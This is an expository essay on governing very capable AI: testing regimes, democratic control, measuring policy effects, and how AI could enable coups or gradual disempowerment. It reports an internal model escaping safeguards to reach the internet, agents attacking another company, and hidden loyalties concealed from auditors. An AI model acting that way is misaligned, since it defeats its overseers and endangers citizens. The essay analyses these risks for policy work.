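# Governing very capable AI: democratic control, authoritarian misuse and the problem of testing policy proposals

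## The proposals and why their results are hard to observe

Very capable AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work, including strategy, research and software. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a January 2026 essay, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. His date may be wrong, but the political question of who gives such systems orders, and who can countermand those orders, is the same whenever they arrive.

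Company leaders, campaigners, researchers and legislators have all published proposals for governing very capable AI. Most of these proposals share two aims. One is democratic control, meaning that citizens can use elections, legislatures, courts or public assemblies to decide and correct how companies and governments build and use AI. The other is to prevent authoritarian misuse, in which people in power in any kind of state use AI to repress others or to escape legal and electoral limits. Finding out whether any of the proposals works is much harder than listing them, partly because of the outcomes they are meant to produce.

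### The proposals

The fullest single list of proposals is in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. He has a stake in the outcome as CEO of Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The kind of rules he favours would bind Anthropic and its competitors alike, but costly tests burden small rivals more than large firms, and chip controls hold back Chinese rivals. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports AI researcher Yann LeCun's complaint that Anthropic exaggerates risks to win rules that would mainly hurt open models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run. Amodei rejects that. Anthropic also has a US defence contract worth up to $200 million, and it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according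 to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These interests don't make his proposals bad, and several would cost Anthropic money.

His first proposal is mandatory testing, which he models on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator that certifies aircraft. Anthropic (2026) gives the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would then check their work. If a significant risk of catastrophe remained, a government agency could fine the company,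 forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The framework is a little softer than the essay on the power to block models. Anthropic presents a range of options for that power, some of which would require the agency to go to court first, and acknowledges that governments might begin with something lighter.

OpenAI had published its own list eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluate OpenAI's and other developers' most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, while Anthropic would keep those laws until Congress passed something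 at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's framework. The White House issued an executive order the same week, and it was milder than either proposal. The order's process is formally voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It gives the evaluating role to the National Security Agency, whereas OpenAI wanted a civilian body, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

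Amodei's limits on government use are based on the observation that trained soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders and a drone army might not. He would put autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts and legislatures, perhaps by giving a legal panel an off switch, and would ban their use at home, including by the police. He would stop agencies from buying bulk personal data that they could not lawfully collect themselves. Anyone facing adverse government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. The research organisation Forethought goes further in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The report covers illegitimate seizures of power by small groups that rely on AI for work that once needed many people. Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers and wants no single person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

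Amodei acknowledges the danger from AI companies, which he called "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments in January, but he proposes few checks on them. Apart from the testing regime, the June essay offers one existing structure, Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and calls on the industry to find mechanisms that go further. Forethought's list is more specific: audits for hidden loyalties (concealed dispositions of an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated rules), security that holds even against senior executives, and access to the best systems for several independent parties. UA.News reports that by 30 November Amodei had added one such mechanism, outside assessors who work inside the company with an employee's access.

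Internationally, he proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny both to adversaries, and reject AI-powered repression at home. He hopes membership will become attractive enough that the whole world eventually joins. OpenAI also wants tighter export controls. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest a different coalition, in which countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union make access to their markets conditional on testing and audits, according to a summary of their commentary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for talks on a framework open to all member states, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

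Supporters of public assemblies would gather a broadly representative group of citizens, give them time and information, and let them decide questions such as how an AI system should treat disputed opinions. Amodei's essay does not mention these assemblies.

It covers wide access to AI only in fragments, such as the right to AI advice. OpenAI gives access more weight. Its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) treats access to AI as a basic condition of taking part in the economy, on a par with literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. The paper also floats a public wealth fund and a four-day week. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that critics see the paper as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI sells access to AI, so its interest here is at least as obvious as Amodei's.

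The remaining proposals are pauses, which vary in strictness. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would limit large training runs and also the research that makes smaller runs more powerful. The limit on research is harder to police, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers how inspectors might do it. A group of researchers writing in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* propose instead that factories stop making chips that can train new models and make only chips that run approved ones. They think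 such a pause could last a decade or more.

In June, Amodei wrote that stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not ask for a pause. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the next, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that society limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards in place before AI reaches each threshold. Neither Anthropic's decisions nor OpenAI's proposal binds anyone else.

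### Four meanings of democratic control

Nearly everyone on this list claims to be defending democracy. They have at least four different arrangements in mind.

The most familiar proposal puts an elected government in charge. OpenAI writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, and Amodei's agency and Sanders's department are both examples of this approach. In a critique with the same title as OpenAI's blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that a legislature that merely ratifies a company's draft does not meet this principle, so lawmakers need the capacity to develop their own policy. Amodei doubts that it is safe to entrust AI entirely to governments or entirely to companies. Putting an elected government in charge gives citizens control only while courts and elections can still overrule the people who run that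 government.

Several elected governments could also take charge jointly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out such a plan in unusual detail, defining AGI as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Nine founding countries would run one project, modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat, and ban frontier training outside it. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to outvote everyone else combined on ordinary questions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or fixing its basic aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could therefore veto a major decision but not make one alone. To stop it from seizing the machines, half the data centres would be in other member countries, every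 founder would have access to kill switches, and decrypting the model would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The author calls the plan tentative and almost certainly wrong in its specifics, and concedes that such a small group is unjust to most of the world's population.

In the third arrangement citizens deliberate. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* quotes a passage from one programme of experiments, which describes a democratic process as one in which a representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides. The passage adds that the results were not binding for the time being. Andy Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* raises an objection of principle. It distinguishes pluralist democracy, in which people with very different values keep some control and some vetoes, from "homogenizing" democracy, in which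 the majority's values settle everything. Masley's example is a town, 80% Catholic, that votes on whether its Muslim residents may build a mosque. If the values of chatbots were put to a vote, he argues, the result would be far more conservative than most people who call for democratic AI expect. His objection concerns which questions an assembly should settle, and he does not object to deliberation about specific government decisions.

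Finally, democratic control can mean giving every citizen a capable AI system, so that nobody gains a decisive advantage. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, sketches a gradual way to do this. Everyone gets an AI assistant below superintelligence. Developers then improve the technology by a step so small that the new generation could not defeat all the old assistants combined, give everyone the new version, and repeat the cycle. A developer that kept the latest version for itself could not win a conflict with everyone else. Dickens gives this approach perhaps a 1–10% chance of overcoming a developer's refusal to share, and doubts that it helps at all if attacking turns out to be easier than defending. He would prefer a pause, and notes that his own scheme has many of the same requirements, including a binding international agreement, monitoring of chips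 and some way to shut down a country that cheats.

These arrangements can conflict. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes wider use, wider participation in development and a wider share of profits from democratic governance, which means a say in the decisions themselves. If the public prefers to restrict a dangerous tool, democratic governance requires less access. The paper's example is drug-discovery software, which relatively few researchers need and which others could use to find toxins. The same restriction can be a success to a voter who wants elected government in charge and a failure to one who wants every citizen to have AI, and no amount of data will settle that disagreement. Anyone who claims that a policy "worked" has to say which arrangement it was meant to protect.

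### From policy to result

A proposal achieves its purpose through four steps: adoption, compliance, an intermediate outcome and the final outcome. Mandatory testing illustrates how each step can fail.

*Adoption* is whether a government enacts the rule, and in what form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The laws researchers can study are therefore probably the ones that changed company behaviour least, and finding that they had little effect would reveal little about the stricter bills.

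*Compliance* is whether the people under the rule follow it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, as Khan reads it, full compliance could still reveal very little. The developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and choose what to redact, and the annual auditor would check the company only against that framework. Some other parts of the blueprint cannot start yet because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI), and the certified assessors who would measure them do not exist. Anthropic admits the same gap in its own plan.

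An *intermediate outcome* is a measurable step on the way to the goal. For example, Anthropic proposes giving developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Anyone with the records could check whether they met the deadline, but people would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Khan notes that four years after a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

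The *final outcome* is what the policy is meant to achieve: no seizure of power, no catastrophe, and citizens who can still remove the people in charge. Success at an earlier link does not guarantee that outcome. Seger and colleagues recount that in early 2023 Meta tried to prevent misuse of its LLaMA language model by giving the weights only to researchers and others it approved case by case. Meta adopted this rule and applied it, but a week later the weights had leaked and anyone could download them.

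The table gives one possible measure of compliance and one intermediate outcome for each family. They are illustrations, and better ones may exist.

| Proposal | Sign of compliance | Intermediate outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with power to block | Evaluators receive the full model and unredacted reports | Share of dangerous faults that evaluators find before release |
| Limits on government use | Agencies stop buying bulk personal data | Share of unlawful orders that military AI refuses in drills |
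| Checks on companies | Outside assessors get the access of an employee | Days from an internal incident to a public report |
| Coalition that denies chips | Members license and inspect exports | Computing power available to states outside the coalition |
| Public assemblies | Officials answer each recommendation | Share of recommendations that change a rule or a model |
| Wide access | Developers offer the same model to all | Gap between the best private and the best public system |
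| Pause | Inspectors find no forbidden training run | Growth in the abilities of the best model |

### Why the last link resists testing

Knowing what a policy did requires knowing its counterfactual, or what would have happened without it. In a drug trial, a control group provides an estimate of this. A worldwide halt to training would have no control group because it would apply everywhere. National and state laws leave other places for comparison, but the laws can affect those places too. A developer that tests a model to comply with a California law will usually sell the same model in Texas. The law then protects people in both states, so comparing the two would show no difference even if the law worked perfectly.

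The events these proposals aim to prevent have also been rare so far, and successful prevention is hard to observe. Forethought suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, so good safeguards would work by preventing that opportunity from arising. If so, the safeguards would succeed without there being any plot to detect. A regulator who blocks a dangerous model has a similar problem, because nobody will learn what the model would have done.

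The technology also changes during the trial. Amodei notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A ten-year study of a testing rule from 2026 would combine results from systems that have little in common, and good results for the early systems might not apply to the later ones.

Who adopts a policy also affects how well it appears to work. Governments and companies act where worry is greatest, and worry often follows trouble. Business Standard reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. In monthly data on companies, pauses will seem to go with security failures, and a careless analyst could conclude that pausing is dangerous, much as hospitals look dangerous if you count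 only where people die. A policy can also look better than it is, if careful organisations adopt rules that they hardly needed.

### A worked example

An example with invented rates shows how rarity alone can make a policy's effect infeasible to measure. Suppose a country without some rule has a 1% chance of a seizure of power each year, and the rule cuts this to 0.5%, which would be a superb result for any policy. Suppose also that a world authority could assign the rule to countries at random, which would remove every difficulty in the previous section except rarity.

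Let r₁ and r₂ be the two yearly rates and n the number of country-years observed in each group (one country watched for one year is one country-year). For rare events, chance makes the measured difference between the groups wobble with a standard error of about √((r₁ + r₂)/n). By the usual convention a study should have no more than a 5% chance of announcing an effect where none exists, which puts the threshold at 1.96 standard errors. It should also have an 80% chance of finding an effect that is really there, which takes another 0.84. Setting the true difference equal to the sum of the two and solving for n gives

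n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

With the invented rates, that is 7.84 × 0.015 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 country-years in each group.

The world has a little under 200 countries. If they were split evenly between a group with the rule and a group without it, the study would take about 48 years. To reach a result, it would have to record about 47 seizures of power in the group without the rule and 24 in the group with it. If the danger existed only in the few countries that host frontier developers, say five, the study would take nearly 1,900 years.

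Poor compliance sharply increases the sample size needed. If half the countries assigned the rule ignored it, the average risk in their group would be 0.75%, the difference between the groups would shrink by half, and n would rise to about 22,000. Even these figures are too low, because the formula treats country-years as independent. They are not, since a few companies supply most of the world's best models, and a hidden loyalty in one model could surface in many countries at once.

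Ten country-years under the rule without a seizure of power would be only weak evidence that it works. The chance of seeing no seizure in that time is about 95% if the rule works as assumed and about 90% if it does nothing. Someone who initially gave the rule a 50% chance of working should therefore raise that estimate to only about 51%.

Larger effects on larger risks are easier to detect. If the yearly risk were 10% and a rule cut it to 1%, about 107 country-years per group would be enough, but around a dozen seizures of power would still occur during the study. Intermediate outcomes are easier to study. If a rule cut the share of incidents that companies report late from 40% to 20%, around a hundred incidents per group would be enough to detect the change. But the claim that prompt reporting makes a seizure of power less likely would still need a separate argument.

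### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better data also has risks. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology in 1980. People often cannot foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. Rules are easy to impose early on, but nobody yet knows what they should contain. By the time people know, companies have customers and investors, armies rely on the product, and those who would lose from any change oppose it. Legislators face the same problem, known as the evidence dilemma, when they must choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until action may come too late.

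Amodei says that this reasoning shaped Anthropic's conduct. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought biological weapons and loss of control were serious prospects but could not say what form they would take or how to test for them. It therefore backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and incidents, hoping that later legislators could use the disclosures to decide what to regulate. Amodei's distrust of early detail comes partly from experience with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. When such a policy fixes a list of requirements, he writes, 95% of the compliance effort is very likely to go to items that turn out to matter little, while some of the largest risks are missed. A legislature would find it much harder to correct this in a law than a company does in its own policy. By June 2026 he judged the risks clear enough for binding rules, and feared that even the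 newest government measures were at least a year behind the technology.

Supporters of a pause focus on the other half of the dilemma, the loss of control, and conclude that it is best to act while control is still easy. The chip proposal relies on the fact that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips and depends on mirrors from a single German firm. A restriction at this point in the supply chain could work today, but it might not in ten years if other countries build their own suppliers. Published model weights already cannot be recalled, because thousands of people have copied them.

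The order in which a government takes its steps therefore matters a lot. Khan's main objection to OpenAI's blueprint is that Congress could override state laws quickly, while the tests and assessors meant to replace them would take years to build, leaving a period with neither. The draft treaty on superintelligence, by contrast, starts with transparency and confidence-building between states and moves to a full halt only later, partly because the political will for a halt does not yet exist. Under Forethought's plan for a joint project, the founding terms would lapse no more than five years after the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner, and the members would then have to negotiate again, using whatever they had learned.

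## Theory: how AI could weaken checks on rulers

No government has yet run on very capable AI, so the case for most of these proposals rests on reasoning about how rulers hold power and what would change if machines did the work of their subordinates. That reasoning starts from the old observation that every ruler, elected or not, needs other people to carry out orders, and that those people can refuse.

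### The dependence argument

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, published a short version of the argument in September 2026 as the first post on the team's blog. He writes that the views are his own, not the company's. He argues that a government holds power because soldiers and police use force on its behalf, officials run its offices, and workers fund it through taxes. He quotes David Hume's remark that rulers have "nothing to support them but" opinion. He thinks autonomous weapons may soon do the work of soldiers, software may do the work of officials, and data centres may produce the revenue that wages produce now. The government would then have much less reason to bargain with the public, even if it still held elections.

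Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. *Need*: a ruler cannot hold power without the work of many people.
2. *Refusal*: those people sometimes withhold their work, and rulers hold back because they know this.
3. *Replacement*: AI can do the same work.
4. *Obedience*: the AI carries out orders that the people would have refused.
5. *No substitute*: no court, rival or foreign power grows strong enough to make up for the lost check.

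If all five are true, a ruler can do things that subordinates used to prevent.

Much of this restraint works without anyone disobeying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that a government cannot badly mistreat the part of the population that supplies its soldiers, because the army might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers can also refuse a particular order, so a cautious ruler will rarely give one they are likely to refuse. Taxes are a looser restraint. Taxpayers seldom refuse to pay, but a government that depends on taxing their wages has a reason to educate them and let them prosper. States that depend on oil revenue have less reason to do so, which is why both Kulveit and colleagues and Forethought use them as a comparison. A government's dependence on soldiers and its dependence on taxpayers could also weaken at different times. For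 example, it might fund itself from taxes on data centres for years while human soldiers still guarded its ministries.

AI could weaken checks on a ruler without replacing everyone whose help the ruler needs. Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 100 people, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the order succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If automation cuts the number to five, the probability rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The figures are invented, and real soldiers watch one another, so they tend to refuse together or not at all. Copies of an AI model behave even more alike. If a ruler finds a way to word an order so that one copy obeys it, ten thousand copies will probably obey it too. But if the model reliably refuses, all ten thousand copies will refuse, which makes them a more dependable check than any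 human army.

### Losing influence without a plot

Nobody has to want this outcome. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary competition could produce it, one sensible decision at a time.

They describe two ways people keep large institutions working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, boycotts and strikes. The other is the influence people have without trying, because institutions need them. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70% of it. Companies make what people want largely because people have money, and people have money largely because companies need their labour. If AI takes over the labour, people lose this second kind of influence. Deliberate action weakens too, because a strike does no damage if nobody needs the workers.

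Governments have their own reasons to automate. A rival state may do it first, AI costs less than human officials in the long run, and if it stays under control it does not take bribes or build up a following. Early results might include less crime and better public services. But politicians might come to ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. Anyone who wanted to review a decision might need more AI to understand it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and contrast it with an absolute form in which people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

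This is a harder problem for policy than a coup. Every step may be legal, so AI that refuses unlawful orders would go along with them all, and AI that does exactly what its owner intends might speed up the process. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out protest movements, backlash and governments that change course. People also act on what they expect, as when bank customers who fear a collapse withdraw their money and cause it. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of extremely powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the AI exists.

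Jedlička is right that the decline would probably not be smooth, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing the same voters and officials who might restrain them. Neither paper measures whether resistance or corporate influence is stronger. The dependence argument suggests that timing matters a lot, because protests and strikes work best while governments and companies still need the people taking part. Jedlička doesn't promise a good outcome either, since he thinks the path may branch, reverse or jump.

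### Three routes to a coup

According to Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, three developments would help anyone who wants to seize power.

The simplest is AI that openly obeys one leader. A head of state has a respectable reason to ask for this, since he or she is often the formal commander of the armed forces. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under threat from a rival hurriedly buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. Forethought recommends training military AI to refuse illegal orders, which targets the obedience premise. It also recommends routing orders through several officers, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. Splitting command targets the replacement premise, because the ruler still needs several people to agree, whatever the robots can do.

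A hidden loyalty is harder to catch. An executive whose company has replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI could order that AI to build a personal loyalty into the next model, which would build it into its successor. By the time an army inspects the drones it is buying, the tampering could be several model generations old. In 2025 Forethought judged existing examples of such deception basic and easy to discover, but expected more advanced AI to hide it far better. Its main remedy is an audit in which outsiders examine the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the training code with a record of every change. The audit also aims to prevent AI from obeying a would-be ruler, in this case a concealed one. It may fail if the developer's AI is much better at hiding the loyalty than the auditors' AI is at finding it. Buying from several suppliers would help, since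 a plotter would have to corrupt more than one company.

Exclusive access to the best AI system can be dangerous even if armies never use robots. A company head or a president with sole use of it could ask it to plan an election campaign, find gaps in constitutional law, or design weapons for automated factories to build in secret. If the army did have robots, the system could hack them. Forethought thinks one developer's AI might contribute more to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. It proposes disclosing what internal models can do, putting weapons research under government oversight, and sharing strong systems with legislators, auditors and, where it is safe, the public. These measures target the no-substitute premise, because other people keep the means to notice and resist a plot even though the plotter's own AI remains just as obedient.

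The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It replies that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, that cutting off information would antagonise other powerful people, and that many leaders would act only if they had an easy chance. The point about terms of service looks weakest, since a government can cancel a contract and look for a more compliant supplier. The other replies are stronger, but they depend on safeguards being in place before a crisis, because a crisis makes it easier to justify rushing.

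### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue in detail for AI agents that refuse unlawful orders, even from the people or bodies that operate them. They want to avoid the "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble. Unlike human officials, an AI agent cannot go to prison for what it does. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes, the proposal builds on the established law of agency, in which people who act for others keep their own duty to obey the law.

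Their clearest example is a prison warden who wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner. The warden forges a note from the prison doctor, the pharmacist withholds a medicine, and this permanently damages the prisoner's sight. In the United States the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The civil rights statute covers only a "person", the medical staff acted on a false note, and some states have very strong immunity from lawsuits.

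O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless they demonstrably follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Courts could cancel orders that trace back to an AI henchman, and government agents could refuse to deal with AI that lacks proof of good behaviour. Banning AI from government altogether would also prevent abuse, but officials may need trusted AI to supervise untrusted AI, and foreign governments might keep using it.

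People disagree about whether the law is the right standard. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early post on the idea, argued that AI which follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That depends on whose preferences it follows, and the danger here is that it follows those of the person giving the orders. Training AI to be ethical could address this danger, but a company would then choose the ethics. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law is a better standard because it comes from legitimate institutions that can also settle disputes about its meaning. They acknowledge that current training methods can't strongly guarantee that AI will follow the law or any other standard.

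### Whose reading of the law

Courts usually settle what the law means after the event, but an AI agent has to decide before it acts. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent using its own judgement might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that agents ready to act on such conclusions could destabilise the legal order. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. The agent would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge or winning a pardon, since these affect the outcome of a case but not whether the act is legal. Prediction works worst for checking rulers, because many rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to come before a court.

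In the United States the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. If AI agents accept these interpretations, an ambitious president can get them to treat an order as lawful by having a lawyer write a memo. If the agents reject them, software overrules an elected official on a legal question, and a statute requiring this might intrude on the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the question open. Relying on courts is also risky, because if a single judge could change how every agent in the country reads a statute, judges would come under great pressure and one judge's mistake would take effect everywhere at once. They suggest that a random panel of judges from around the country hear such cases first.

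A ruler with a majority can change the law instead of arguing over how to interpret it. Law-following AI would then carry out the new law, perhaps very thoroughly. In this respect it is a weaker check than the people it replaces. A police officer can refuse an order that is legal but cruel, while an AI that only follows the law would have no grounds to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many immoral actions are legal and that the law sometimes requires them. They also think legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to develop, and agents that followed every law to the letter would never disobey.

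AI agents could give the constitution priority over ordinary laws, and so ignore a decree cancelling an election. The ruler would then need enough support to amend the constitution, although someone must still decide what it forbids. Changing the law also takes time and usually happens in public, which gives opponents a warning that a secret order does not. The most direct response is to add prohibitions that do not depend on existing law. Forethought would have AI refuse to help insert hidden loyalties, which may not be illegal, and would stop government AI from serving partisan interests. But a rule written by a company has less legitimacy than a law, and the ruler's majority can repeal one written by a legislature.

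Legal scholars and computer scientists raised further objections to law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), one concern was that AI would apply every rule so strictly that laws which officials now enforce with discretion would become oppressive. Participants also asked whether AI should read a statute by its wording or its purpose, and whether treating AI as a potential lawbreaker draws attention away from the company that built it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software, and that legislators did not write them for billions of fast-moving agents. Few workshop participants disputed the central case for using law-following AI in government: the threat of lawsuits deters government AI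 less than it deters human officials.

### Many competing systems

Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, calls concentrated power the greatest risk and wants many competing AI systems, including open-weight models. Ramez Naam is an investor and novelist who spent thirteen years at Microsoft and grew up with family stories of dictatorship in Egypt. He compares AI with the printing press. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI declared that the Church had to keep full control of the presses because they could spread evils as well as useful books. Naam thinks the Pope had good reason to fear for the Church but not for the world.

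Naam also sees no natural monopoly, because customers can easily switch between models. He argues that broad access lets defenders secure their own systems, though he expects break-ins to get worse in the near term. He adds that developers could use one another's AI to check for faults. He notes that many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models, so keeping a model closed does not prevent misuse.

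Competition weakens the no-substitute premise, because no company or government would have the only strong AI, but it does less about obedience. If five companies all sell an army drones that follow any order, having more suppliers doesn't increase the number of people who might refuse the ruler's orders.

The usual reply to Naam is that dangerous capabilities would spread along with useful ones. Ball shares Naam's fear of concentrated power, but thinks the balance would also be wrong in a world where any malicious person could easily harm thousands or millions of others. He reads the American founders as wanting power to check power, not to be scattered as widely as possible. He also cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company. More competition would not by itself stop agents from going beyond their assigned tasks. Ball's employer sells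 closed models, so it stands to gain if governments restrict open ones.

The main question is whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same AI, and the answer may differ by field. A software maker can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but nobody can do the same for human bodies. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction, so this disagreement is at least partly about what the models can do. Forethought's plan to share the riskier capabilities only with several trusted organizations might provide counterweights without spreading the danger as far, but someone would have to choose those organizations.

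### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether AI will take effect as quickly as many of these arguments require. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing new methods from making useful products, and both from adoption, which is slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. If armies and ministries adopt AI as slowly, courts, legislatures and professions will have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider it more important to make society resilient than to keep AI in a few hands.

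If they are right, the replacement premise could stay false for many years. But one security service may automate quickly even if the wider economy adopts AI slowly, and a leader with exclusive access to the best system would not need anyone else to adopt it. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. Slow adoption also does not rule out the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is itself gradual. Institutions might also fail to use the extra time. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt itself to superintelligence. It cites an earlier prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe, but society has not rejected them.

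### Handing decisions to AI

In late 2026 people in the AI industry argued publicly over "handoverism", the idea of letting AI take charge. Axios had reported, citing unnamed sources, that top AI executives were pushing back against a view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter reproduces much of the exchange, believes the claim came largely from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI and calls the framing uncharitable at best. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he held such a view. He wrote that people have defended autocracy for millennia as faster or better than democracy, and that the argument against them applies "word for word" to government by AI. Mowshowitz finds this consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a counterexample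 was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation that Amodei did not give. Neither an anonymous claim nor a chief executive's denial is good evidence of what a company's staff privately believe.

Amodei distinguishes government by AI from the automation of tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. His views on automating such tasks are mixed. He points out that in early November Anthropic said it did not expect that its model Claude could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Government by AI is hard to separate from the automation of tasks, because large tasks contain decisions. For example, an AI system that selects tax returns for audit is doing routine work, but it is also deciding whom the state investigates.

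People disagree more deeply about whether human control can last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge by using well-behaved AI to monitor other AI, and he thinks the current course will not achieve this. Mowshowitz objects that even Barak's plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies dislike the idea of handing control to AI but have no better plan, and the only alternative he knows of that is no worse is not to build superintelligence. "Roon", who works at OpenAI, observes that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal, and that those that bet on it have tended to succeed. If that is right, the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could lead to a handover even if every executive had sincerely rejected it. Apollo Research, an AI safety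 organisation, proposes the more modest step of having companies report how much of their AI development they have automated, so that the government can at least see a handover coming.

### What would have to be true

The conclusions of these theories are all conditional. If AI can replace soldiers and officials, obeys one person and has no rival, a small group could rule without anyone else's consent. If institutions adapt faster than AI spreads, citizens could keep control. Both can be correct because they start from different premises.

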